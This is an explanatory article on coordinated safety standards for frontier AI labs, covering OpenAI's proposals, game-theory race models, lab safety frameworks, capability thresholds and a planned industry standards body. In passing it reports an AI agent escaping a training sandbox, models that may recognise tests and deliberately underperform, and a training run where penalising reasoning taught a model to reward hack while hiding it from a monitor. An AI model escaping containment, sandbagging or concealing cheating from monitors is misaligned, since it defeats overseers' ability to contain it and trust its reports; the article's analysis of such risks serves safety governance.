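# Coordinated safety measures for AI near superintelligence: shared lab standards, resilience institutions and government agencies

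## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

Coordinated safety measures for advanced AI are steps that competing companies, governments and outside bodies take together to prevent very capable AI systems from causing large-scale harm. They include safety rules shared by several companies, audits of whether the companies follow them, government testing, and defences that work no matter who built the AI. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, proposed such a package in November 2025. By the end of 2026, governments and rival companies had included parts of it in plans, voluntary accords and draft laws.

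The companies concerned are frontier labs, which develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some of them expect to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans across most intellectual work. AI that far exceeds the best humans in only some important fields is near-superintelligent.

Two dangers dominate the discussion. One is catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to cause harm on a very large scale. The usual example is a biological attack by someone who could not have made the pathogen without a model's help. The other arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of more capable successors with little human work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but that people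 still chose most of the goals. AI systems therefore do not yet fully drive the development of their successors. Fortune (2026) described the fear that, once they do, an "intelligence explosion" would follow and research on making AI follow human intentions would not keep up.

Someone who wants to misuse a model has to obtain it, and usually some materials as well, so outsiders have several chances to stop them. But runaway self-improvement could happen inside a lab before the lab has released anything, when a rule about products on sale would not apply.

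### Five recommendations and two forecasts

The proposal appeared on 6 November 2025 in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), a short post with no individual authors. It contains five recommendations:

1. Frontier labs should agree on shared safety principles, pass on safety research and news of fresh risks, and find ways to race less. OpenAI's example was a common standard for control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards around a model would hold even if the model worked against them.
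2. Public oversight should grow with the capability of the systems.
3. Society should build an "AI resilience ecosystem", resilience being its ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm by AI.
4. Labs and governments should keep measuring and reporting what AI does in practice, for instance to jobs.
5. Adults should be able to use AI on their own terms, within broad bounds that society sets.

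The second recommendation rests on a disagreement about the future. One view is that AI is "normal technology", which will spread as the printing press and the internet did and leave people time to adapt. On this view, conventional policy should work, including encouraging innovation, protecting the privacy of conversations with AI, and having companies and the federal government work together to defend against misuse. OpenAI added that AI about as capable as that of late 2025 should face few new rules, and certainly not a different set in each of the fifty states.

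The other school expects superintelligence to arrive and spread faster than anything humanity has dealt with before. In that case, OpenAI would keep most of the measures above, but it doubts that "typical regulation" could do much. It proposes that labs work closely with the executive branch and with agencies in several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

Only some of the recommendations depend on which forecast is right. OpenAI said resilience is essential "in either scenario". Measurement and individual access also make sense in both, though the company did not say so. Close work with the agencies of several countries applies only to the fast scenario. OpenAI did not tie shared lab standards to either scenario. They would do some good in both, but the reasons it gave for them (control evaluations and race dynamics) matter much more in the fast one. If AI is normal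 technology, a careless lab mostly harms people whom courts and regulators can later protect, and rivals have less need to agree on anything in advance.

If ordinary regulation would be too slow for a fast transition, that is as good a reason to pass binding rules before the transition starts as it is to work directly with agencies. OpenAI does not explain in the post why it preferred to work with agencies.

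The proposal's two historical comparisons also have limits. OpenAI compared shared lab standards to building codes and fire standards, which have saved many lives. But building codes usually come with inspectors who can stop the work, and an agreement among labs does not. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives a fuller history that also includes hydrant networks, professional fire departments and independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories. OpenAI compared resilience to cybersecurity, where no single policy or company protected the internet. A whole field grew up, with encryption, monitoring and emergency response teams, and it cut the risk to a level that society could live with. That worked partly because most break-ins are survivable and defenders learn from them. It is less clear that anyone could learn from an engineered pandemic in the same way.

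### What changed after 2023

OpenAI had asked for more two and a half years earlier. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), signed by chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, put forward three ideas. First, leading developers should coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Second, an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, should oversee every effort above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance and restrict deployment. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the measures such an authority might require, and individual countries could then make those measures law. Third, researchers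 needed to find out how to make a superintelligence safe, because nobody knew how.

The 2025 post does not include the inspector or the cap. It mentions a slowdown of the whole field only as a decision that safety research might one day inform, and it replaces the authority's powers with "accountability to public institutions". Its main addition is resilience. It would still spare developers well below the frontier from burdens such as licences and audits.

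Much of the older programme came back in 2026. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that Congress require the most capable models to undergo government evaluation before release. Days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's current chief scientist, again called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed. In September, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that advanced AI "demands more than voluntary commitments". He endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had earlier declined to back, citing the recent jump in capabilities. Although the company no longer wanted the states to wait, it still had some objection to a patchwork of state laws, since its June blueprint would have a federal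 framework override state rules on the same frontier risks.

### Why one careful lab is not enough

A lab that believes all this faces two difficulties if it is careful on its own. Its care does nothing about the models that other labs build, and it may lose its place at the frontier, along with whatever influence that place gives it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 lab employees, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Pachocki (2026), for example, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he did not think greatly accelerating AI research was the right collective action, but that OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

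Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names the standard model of this predicament. A small example with invented numbers shows how it works. Two labs, A and B, share a market worth 12 points. If they make the same choice about safety work, each gets 6. A lab that cuts safety work while its rival does not moves faster and takes 9, leaving 3. If both keep up the work, there is no catastrophe. If one cuts it, the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, and if both do, 30%. A catastrophe costs each lab 10 points. It costs everyone else far more, but neither lab counts that. Subtracting the expected loss from each lab's share of the market gives these payoffs, with Lab A's first:

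| | Lab B keeps safety work | Lab B cuts safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A keeps safety work** | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| **Lab A cuts safety work** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 7 by cutting corners and 6 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 3 by doing the same and 1 by being careful. So A should cut corners in either case, and B should reason the same way. Each ends up with 3, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if both were careful. Goodwill does not help, because a lab gains a point by cutting corners even when it is certain its rival will be careful.

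A penalty of more than 1 point removes a lab's incentive to cut safety when its rival is careful, and a penalty of more than 2 points removes it whatever the rival does. These are expected penalties, so if auditors catch only half of the violations, the fines must be twice as large.

Now let a catastrophe cost each lab 20 points instead of 10, perhaps because the law makes labs pay for more of the damage, or because the people in charge count their own lives among the losses:

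| | Lab B keeps safety work | Lab B cuts safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A keeps safety work** | 6, 6 | −1, 5 |
| **Lab A cuts safety work** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

If its rival is careful, a lab now does best by being careful too, since it gets 6 instead of 5. But if the rival cuts corners, the lab still does best by cutting corners, since it gets 0 instead of −1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A lab's only reason to cut corners is now the fear that its rival will, so the outcome depends on whether the labs trust each other.

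The example also shows how much trust the labs need. Let *L* be what a catastrophe costs a lab, and *q* the probability that Lab A gives to B's being careful. Cutting brings A 3 extra points of market. It adds 20 percentage points of risk if B is careful, but only 10 if B has already cut. Care is therefore the better choice when

0.1 × *L* × (1 + *q*) > 3, that is, when *q* > 30/*L* − 1.

When *L* is 20, Lab A must think its rival is more likely than not to be careful. When *L* is 25, a 20% chance that the rival will be careful is enough. Above 30, Lab A doesn't need to trust its rival, and below 15, even certainty that the rival will be careful is not enough.

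This result depends on the assumption that the second careless lab adds less risk than the first. If each careless lab had an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the joint risk would be 36%, and trust would be decisive only when *L* is between 15 and about 19. Trust is also harder with more labs. A lab that thinks each of five rivals has an independent 90% chance of taking care can be only 59% confident that all five will.

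The benchmark *GT-HarmBench* (2026) models capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Recent conduct does not quite fit the prisoner's dilemma. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox (a closed-off environment meant to contain it), and accepted what it called "a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next models in November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Labs can evidently be careful alone for some weeks, but nobody has shown that they can do it for a year.

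There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development each round, without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. It also earned more per round, whatever the rival chose. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the payoffs for the same game as 2.4 for Unsafe and 1.0 for Safe against a Safe rival, and 2.0 and 0.6 against an Unsafe one. Two Unsafe players therefore earned more per round than two Safe ones. Unsafe's only disadvantage was a growing risk that a player who won or tied would lose everything.

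Raising the maximum for that risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often participants chose Unsafe. They were more likely to choose it just after their opponent had, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. These findings were exploratory, made after the researchers' registered hypotheses had failed, and the participants were not running companies. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, as it does in the older model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), whereas an AI catastrophe would also hit the careful lab. Still, the pattern is closer to the second table than to the first. It suggests that much of the benefit of a shared standard would come from letting each lab see that the others are keeping it.

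### Who does what

OpenAI's 2026 documents divide the work among four groups. One is government agencies, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both already test OpenAI's models, according to the company's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

| Group | Main tasks | Limits |
|---|---|---|
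| Frontier labs | Test models for severe risks, publish safety rules, guard unreleased models against theft, report serious incidents | Each has a commercial reason to do less |
| External auditors | Check every year whether a lab keeps its rules; examine its safeguards and its progress towards self-improving AI | Depend on the access they get |
| Government agencies | Evaluate the most capable models before release, certify assessors, advise policymakers | Under OpenAI's blueprint CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release |
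| Outside defenders | Repair software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect and respond to outbreaks | Do not control what the labs build |

Nobody in the table has the job of punishing a lab that breaks a shared standard. OpenAI's blueprint asks for "enforceable consequences" when a company fails in its legal duties, but this does not cover the agreement among labs. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed that labs accept common limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each limit. As Constantin pointed out, it did not say where the first limit should be, who would check on the labs, or what would happen to a lab that went past it.

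## Deciding what a shared standard must require

A lab can tell whether its rivals are following a standard only if the standard is specific enough to make violations identifiable. It must state which developers and models it covers, including whether it covers models that are never released outside the lab. It must also set out how capable a model must be before extra duties apply, which tests show that a model has reached that level, what safeguards the lab must then adopt, and when the lab must stop.

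The labs have already drafted much of what a shared standard must require. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, proposed in 2023 that companies publish safety frameworks, which are rules that link capability thresholds to tests, safeguards and decisions to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one. Lawmakers now draw on these frameworks, which is one reason *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. But each company wrote its own framework, and two frameworks can use similar words for different things.

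### Whom the standard covers

A standard that applied to every AI company would burden small firms with paperwork about dangers their models cannot pose. Lawmakers have tended to draw the line by training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed a year later, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Compute is a convenient measure because a lab knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, auditors can check the figure against records of chip use, and a model's poor performance on a test cannot bring it below the threshold.

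The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. In April 2026, Meta said its new methods could match its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute" (Fortune, 2026). Suppose a standard covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the first model with some dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, another lab could build an equally capable model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the standard would not cover it. Regulators could lower the threshold, but then it would also cover less efficient developers whose models are far from having that ability.

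Measured capability is closer to what people are worried about, but a lab learns it only after training at least part of the model. The tests also cost money, and a small developer would have to run them to find out whether it was exempt from testing.

It makes more sense to use compute to determine which developers must test their models, and capability to determine which safeguards they must adopt. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a similar rule from October 2024, which required the company to make a full assessment whenever "effective compute", which also counts gains from better algorithms, had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made after initial training. A shared standard could do the same and also require developers to test any model that matches a covered model on public benchmarks, however little compute it used.

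### Thresholds and the tests for them

A threshold for misuse depends on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do with other tools. Suppose 100 science graduates attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task without any AI, and 5 succeed. Another 100 have the model, and 12 succeed. The lab could truthfully report that the model more than doubled the success rate, or that 88% of people failed even with its help. A rule about "significant" help could therefore be read to cover this model or to exclude it.

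The result is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0.07 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100),

or roughly −1 to +15 percentage points. If a model reaches the threshold only when a test proves uplift, this one is below it. If the lab has to rule out an increase of 10 points, the model has reached it. The standard therefore has to put the burden of proof on somebody. Anthropic took it on in 2024, when it replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

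Written tests are cheaper than trials with people, but the choice of test can decide the outcome. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* compares several labs' models on tests of chemical and biological capability. On VCT, Meta's model scored 51.9, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 49.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.9. On HPCT the order was reversed, with Gemini at 64.3, GPT-5.4 at 63.0 and Meta's model at 60.9. Of these three, only Meta's model would exceed a cut-off of 50 on VCT, and only the other two would exceed a cut-off of 62 on HPCT. A shared standard therefore has to name its tests, including its control evaluations. Even then, the results may not be reliable, because a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

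Some thresholds concern a lab's whole research effort. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year instead.

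In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that model to be short of the threshold. Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both findings can be true. But a shared rule would have to specify which one triggers the extra duties, or labs will pick the one that suits them.

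### Five frameworks on biological weapons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reported an emerging consensus among the forum's member companies on a core threshold for biological weapons, but the labs' own frameworks implement it through rather different rules.

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December. The table compares that policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The last row describes xAI's approach as of December 2025 (xAI, 2025). xAI issued a new version in June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

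| Lab and version | What triggers extra duties | What the lab must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, v3.4, July 2026 | *Known weapons:* significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage. *Novel weapons:* a model that can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need | *Known weapons:* keep "ASL-3" protections, including filters that block dangerous exchanges, vetting of exempt users, a search for ways round the filters, and security against theft. *Novel weapons:* extend these to more uses and advise policymakers on detection |
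| OpenAI, v2, April 2025 | *High:* meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. *Critical:* helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carrying out the whole process without people | *High:* safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. *Critical:* such safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, v3.1, April 2026 | A "critical capability level", which the September 2025 version defined as help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale; since April 2026 also a "tracked" level | Make a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and have a company governance body approve it before general release |
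| Meta, v2, April 2026 | Specific catastrophic outcomes to which a model could contribute | Add safeguards and judge the risk that remains; Meta rated Muse Spark Contemplating "moderate or lower risk" on this basis |
| xAI, December 2025 | Behaviours that make an attack likelier: vulnerability to misuse, worrying tendencies such as deceit, and dual-use skills | Test for each behaviour and reduce it |

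Suppose the invented model that raised the success rate from 5% to 12% has filters that stop nearly all dangerous requests. If Anthropic judged the help significant, it would have to apply the ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It is hard to tell whether the model would meet OpenAI's High threshold, which AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Meta could judge the model to be within bounds, because its verdict on Muse Spark Contemplating took account of the safeguards and applied to use within the company's own Meta AI product. So one lab may report that a model has crossed a line and another that it is within bounds, even though both use the same filters. The labels would mislead anyone comparing the two. Someone who stole the model could also remove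 the filters.

The baseline matters at least as much. If other companies' current models would already enable 11 novices in 100 to succeed, the new model might add 7 percentage points compared with having no AI but only 1 compared with those rivals. A lab that measured each new model against the tools available at the time could truthfully report every year that its latest model made hardly any difference, even as the number of capable novices kept climbing. OpenAI avoids this by fixing its baseline at 2021. Anthropic does something similar for novel weapons, and its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

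The safeguards column isn't uniform either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also found it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's protections against misuse had to provide. To address the risk of novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make its models hard for even well-funded attackers to steal or trick, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if other companies don't.

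Labs could agree that a model reaches a common threshold if, with its safeguards removed, the developer cannot rule out that it raises the share of science graduates who complete an agreed set of stand-in tasks by more than 5 percentage points, compared with the tools of 2023. The figure and the date are illustrative. Even this modest rule would be expensive to apply. If 5% of people succeeded both with and without the model, the lab would need about 150 people in each group for the 95% confidence interval to exclude a 5-point rise.

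### Models that stay inside the lab

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, which he heads, had long advocated risk assessments for commercially released models. A rule limited to such models would not cover AI self-improvement inside a lab.

Anthropic's own policy goes further by requiring the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover its public models and any internal model whose risks of sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those already reported. It must always cover internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model poses such greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. That is a long time in a company whose models write most of the code. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal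 deployment, and it would be better to start the deadline from that review.

Skill with biological weapons is not enough to bring an internal model into these reports, although an employee with an unfiltered model could misuse it as easily as a customer could. Anthropic recommends that labs with models that automate research guard against malicious insiders, including the chief executive, but this is again advice to the industry. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI-research abilities. A shared standard could apply every threshold from the first large-scale internal use and let labs use lighter filters for staff they vet and monitor.

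### When the lab must stop

A promise to stop needs to specify what triggers the stop, what stops (release, internal use or training), and who, other than the project's managers, decides when work may resume. Existing promises are weak on all three points.

Anthropic commits to delaying development and release in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its automated-research threshold. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it has at least matched them. Neither commitment covers the most likely case, in which several labs are close together and one of them is careless, or applies to a model that has only crossed a biological threshold. AiNews reported that OpenAI, by contrast, may adjust its requirements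 if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

These are the conditional promises one would expect in a stag hunt, but neither framework gives a lab reason to trust its rivals. A shared stopping rule could provide that reason by binding all the labs at once.

Labs sometimes stop without being required to, as Anthropic did in November. Anthropic (2026) had made clear in April that its policy lets it stop whenever it sees fit, but rivals can't base their plans on Anthropic choosing to do so. OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence would add more stopping points.

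The company usually decides whether to resume. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other labs' models being dangerous anyway. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticised Google for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. A body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might take over part of this work.

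### Precise rules or general goals

Anthropic began with precise rules and has moved away from them. Its 2023 policy required evaluations every three months and a sixfold safety buffer between the tested model and the danger, and it set how much compute to spend drawing out a model's abilities. A year later Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had not designed some tests to establish the buffer, because its methods could not measure one with confidence. The short interval had also pushed its teams to run frequent tests rather than better ones. By 2026 the company had concluded that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and it now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

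That is a reasonable lesson for one company, but it suits a shared standard less well because, as Anthropic concedes, developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. The old rules at least let people see when the company had broken them, for example by missing a deadline by three days. It is much harder to show that a lab has broken a requirement to make a strong argument.

Precise requirements work best where the facts are easy to establish and slow to go out of date, as with deadlines, disclosures, baselines and the independence of reviewers. A standard can also be made precise by borrowing existing definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts as loss of control any autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. General goals work better for blocking misuse, because the methods change whenever attackers find a way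 round them, but someone independent then has to judge whether a lab has met the goals. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Five rival companies could hardly renegotiate a shared standard that quickly, so it should contain little that will need changing within a month.

### From a finding to a clause

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs read it for signs of misbehaviour. In training, a model can learn to "reward hack", or earn a good score without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

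Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes one small training run that fed into no production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

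If the 26% fairly measures the increase in hacks, every 100 at the start became 126. In that case, unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that searched the reasoning for telltale words would have reported a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

A clause to prevent this might read:

> A developer shall not let the content of a covered model's written reasoning affect any reward or penalty in training. Research runs are exempt if the developer neither deploys the resulting models nor trains deployed models on their output. A developer that discovers a breach shall disclose it within 30 days, name the affected models, and stop citing those models' reasoning as evidence that they are safe.

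The exemption lets researchers repeat Google's comparison. The word "content" means labs can still penalise reasoning for its length. Labs also teach models to reason by showing them selected examples, and dropping every example that mentions cheating could have a similar effect. But selecting examples is an ordinary step in training, so it would be better to require labs to disclose such filters than to ban selection.

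Since Google's case was an accident, a promise would not have prevented it. An auditor could draw a random sample of stored training episodes, delete the reasoning, and rerun the lab's grading program. If the scores change, the reasoning was affecting them. If the grader is an AI model, its scores may vary anyway, so the auditor would also regrade some unaltered episodes for comparison. The lab would have to keep the episodes and the grader, but Anthropic already plans to log all critical development work. The auditor could also look for hacks in the finished solutions and track how many the model had mentioned. A rise like Google's would not prove a breach, but the lab should have to explain it.

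A lab has some reason to follow the clause even if no other lab does, because honest reasoning helps its engineers find faults, and Google already avoids penalising reasoning. But the lab would be at a disadvantage when customers or officials compare labs, because a model that still mentions its shortcuts looks worse than a rival's model that has learned to omit them, even if the rival's model cheats more. The lab would also have to open its grading code to outsiders while its competitors kept theirs closed, and it could not tell whether they were following the same rule.

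## Setting up a standards body among competing labs

Rival labs will not readily show each other their grading code, so a clause like this one needs a separate body to write, revise and enforce it. An industry can run such a body itself, as a self-regulatory organisation that sets rules for its members and can penalise them. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokers under a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. By September, three of the leading labs were working on one.

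### The founders' choices

The founders have to decide which labs to include. A small group can agree quickly, but its standards don't cover the rivals it leaves out. Hassabis would let the body choose benchmarks and treat any developer whose model meets them as a frontier lab, wherever it is based and whether or not it releases its weights. Whoever controls the benchmarks would then decide which competitors have to submit to testing.

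Voting is just as awkward. If every member has a veto, the standard will be whatever the least willing lab accepts. If a majority decides, two of three founders can impose a rule that mainly hurts the third. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. But a bare majority gives little protection, because on a board of seven independents and six industry members, industry needs to win over only one independent. The body could require a majority of the independents, as well as a majority of the full board, to approve any loosening of a rule. It could also stop the labs from choosing the independents.

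Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which charged the issuers whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that only money from outside the industry pay for writing the standards, while the labs pay for shared testing tools. Having so few funders is also a problem, because if three labs contribute equally and one leaves, the body loses a third of its budget. The founders would do well to collect several years' fees in advance.

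A voluntary body cannot fine a lab more than membership is worth to that lab, because the lab would resign instead. In the first version of the two-lab example, a body that caught half of all violations would need fines of more than 4 points to keep a lab careful whatever its rival did. Membership would then have to be worth more than 4 of the 6 points that a lab earns when both are careful, and a safety badge is unlikely to be worth that much.

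A government can make membership that valuable by barring nonmembers from the market. Under Hassabis's plan, labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

The heads of all three labs want a body that certifies compliance and can limit access to dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but they differ over who should hold that power. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, able to block unsafe models. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, preferred independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. But Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace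 ...*, concluded from finance that self-regulation can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight.

Recent events give Gadinis some support. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's strongest models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any set procedure, as Axios reported. But a private body could only have given officials a reason to think the order unnecessary, and could not have stopped it.

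### The Frontier Model Forum and Appia

The Frontier Model Forum is one of two industry bodies that already do part of a standards body's work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023 to promote safety research, independent evaluations and best practices, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum's mandates are to identify good practice and support standards, advance research, and help companies, governments and academics share information. It has published reports on capability assessments, safeguards and third-party assessment, helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million, and arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members.

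The trade body reported a consensus on biological thresholds, but each company was still free to write its own rules. One can hardly expect more when the body does not penalize members who ignore it.

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation in June to write specifications for checking whether a product or process meets a given standard. Its backers include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It plans to publish test criteria, guidelines for assessors and a classification of components, according to *Google, Microsoft et OpenAI soutiennent l'initiative « Appia AI Standards »*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. OpenAI hopes many users can then rely on evidence gathered once. For example, a hospital buying an application could use an existing assessment of the underlying model instead of commissioning its own, and one country's institute could trust another's results.

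Appia would translate existing standards into questions that an assessor can answer. Someone else would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because even with a better checklist, an assessor can't tell whether safeguards are "sufficient" when the standard gives no further criteria.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is more ambitious, but the companies have said little about it publicly. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The more specific details come from unnamed sources.

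The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three labs had been talking even before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the name was still tentative and that nobody had set out the body's enforcement powers. The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

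李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of what the sources said. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had discussed possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Its candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not yet contacted some of the people on the list. The Authority will need a rule on which ties to a lab disqualify someone, since many of the best-qualified people in this small field have such ties, as Christiano does.

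An earlier plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop in July, was for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to unnamed sources in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. It was unclear who would fund the regulator, what it would test, or how the SEC would oversee AI companies. A draft executive order later stalled. Stan attributed this to a lack of support inside the administration, whereas 李 pointed to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. The White House then reportedly told the three labs to agree among themselves before the government did anything more. Londono (2026) wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that a voluntary commitment released soon afterwards by the White House and leading companies also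 "charts a path toward a self-regulation standard".

The working group had not settled two disputes, one over scope and the other over whether the Authority should run tests itself. On scope, the group did not expect to assess Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round, though the Authority could cover them later if their models reached its thresholds. On testing, some in the group doubted CAISI had the resources for all the testing frontier models need, and wanted to add more.

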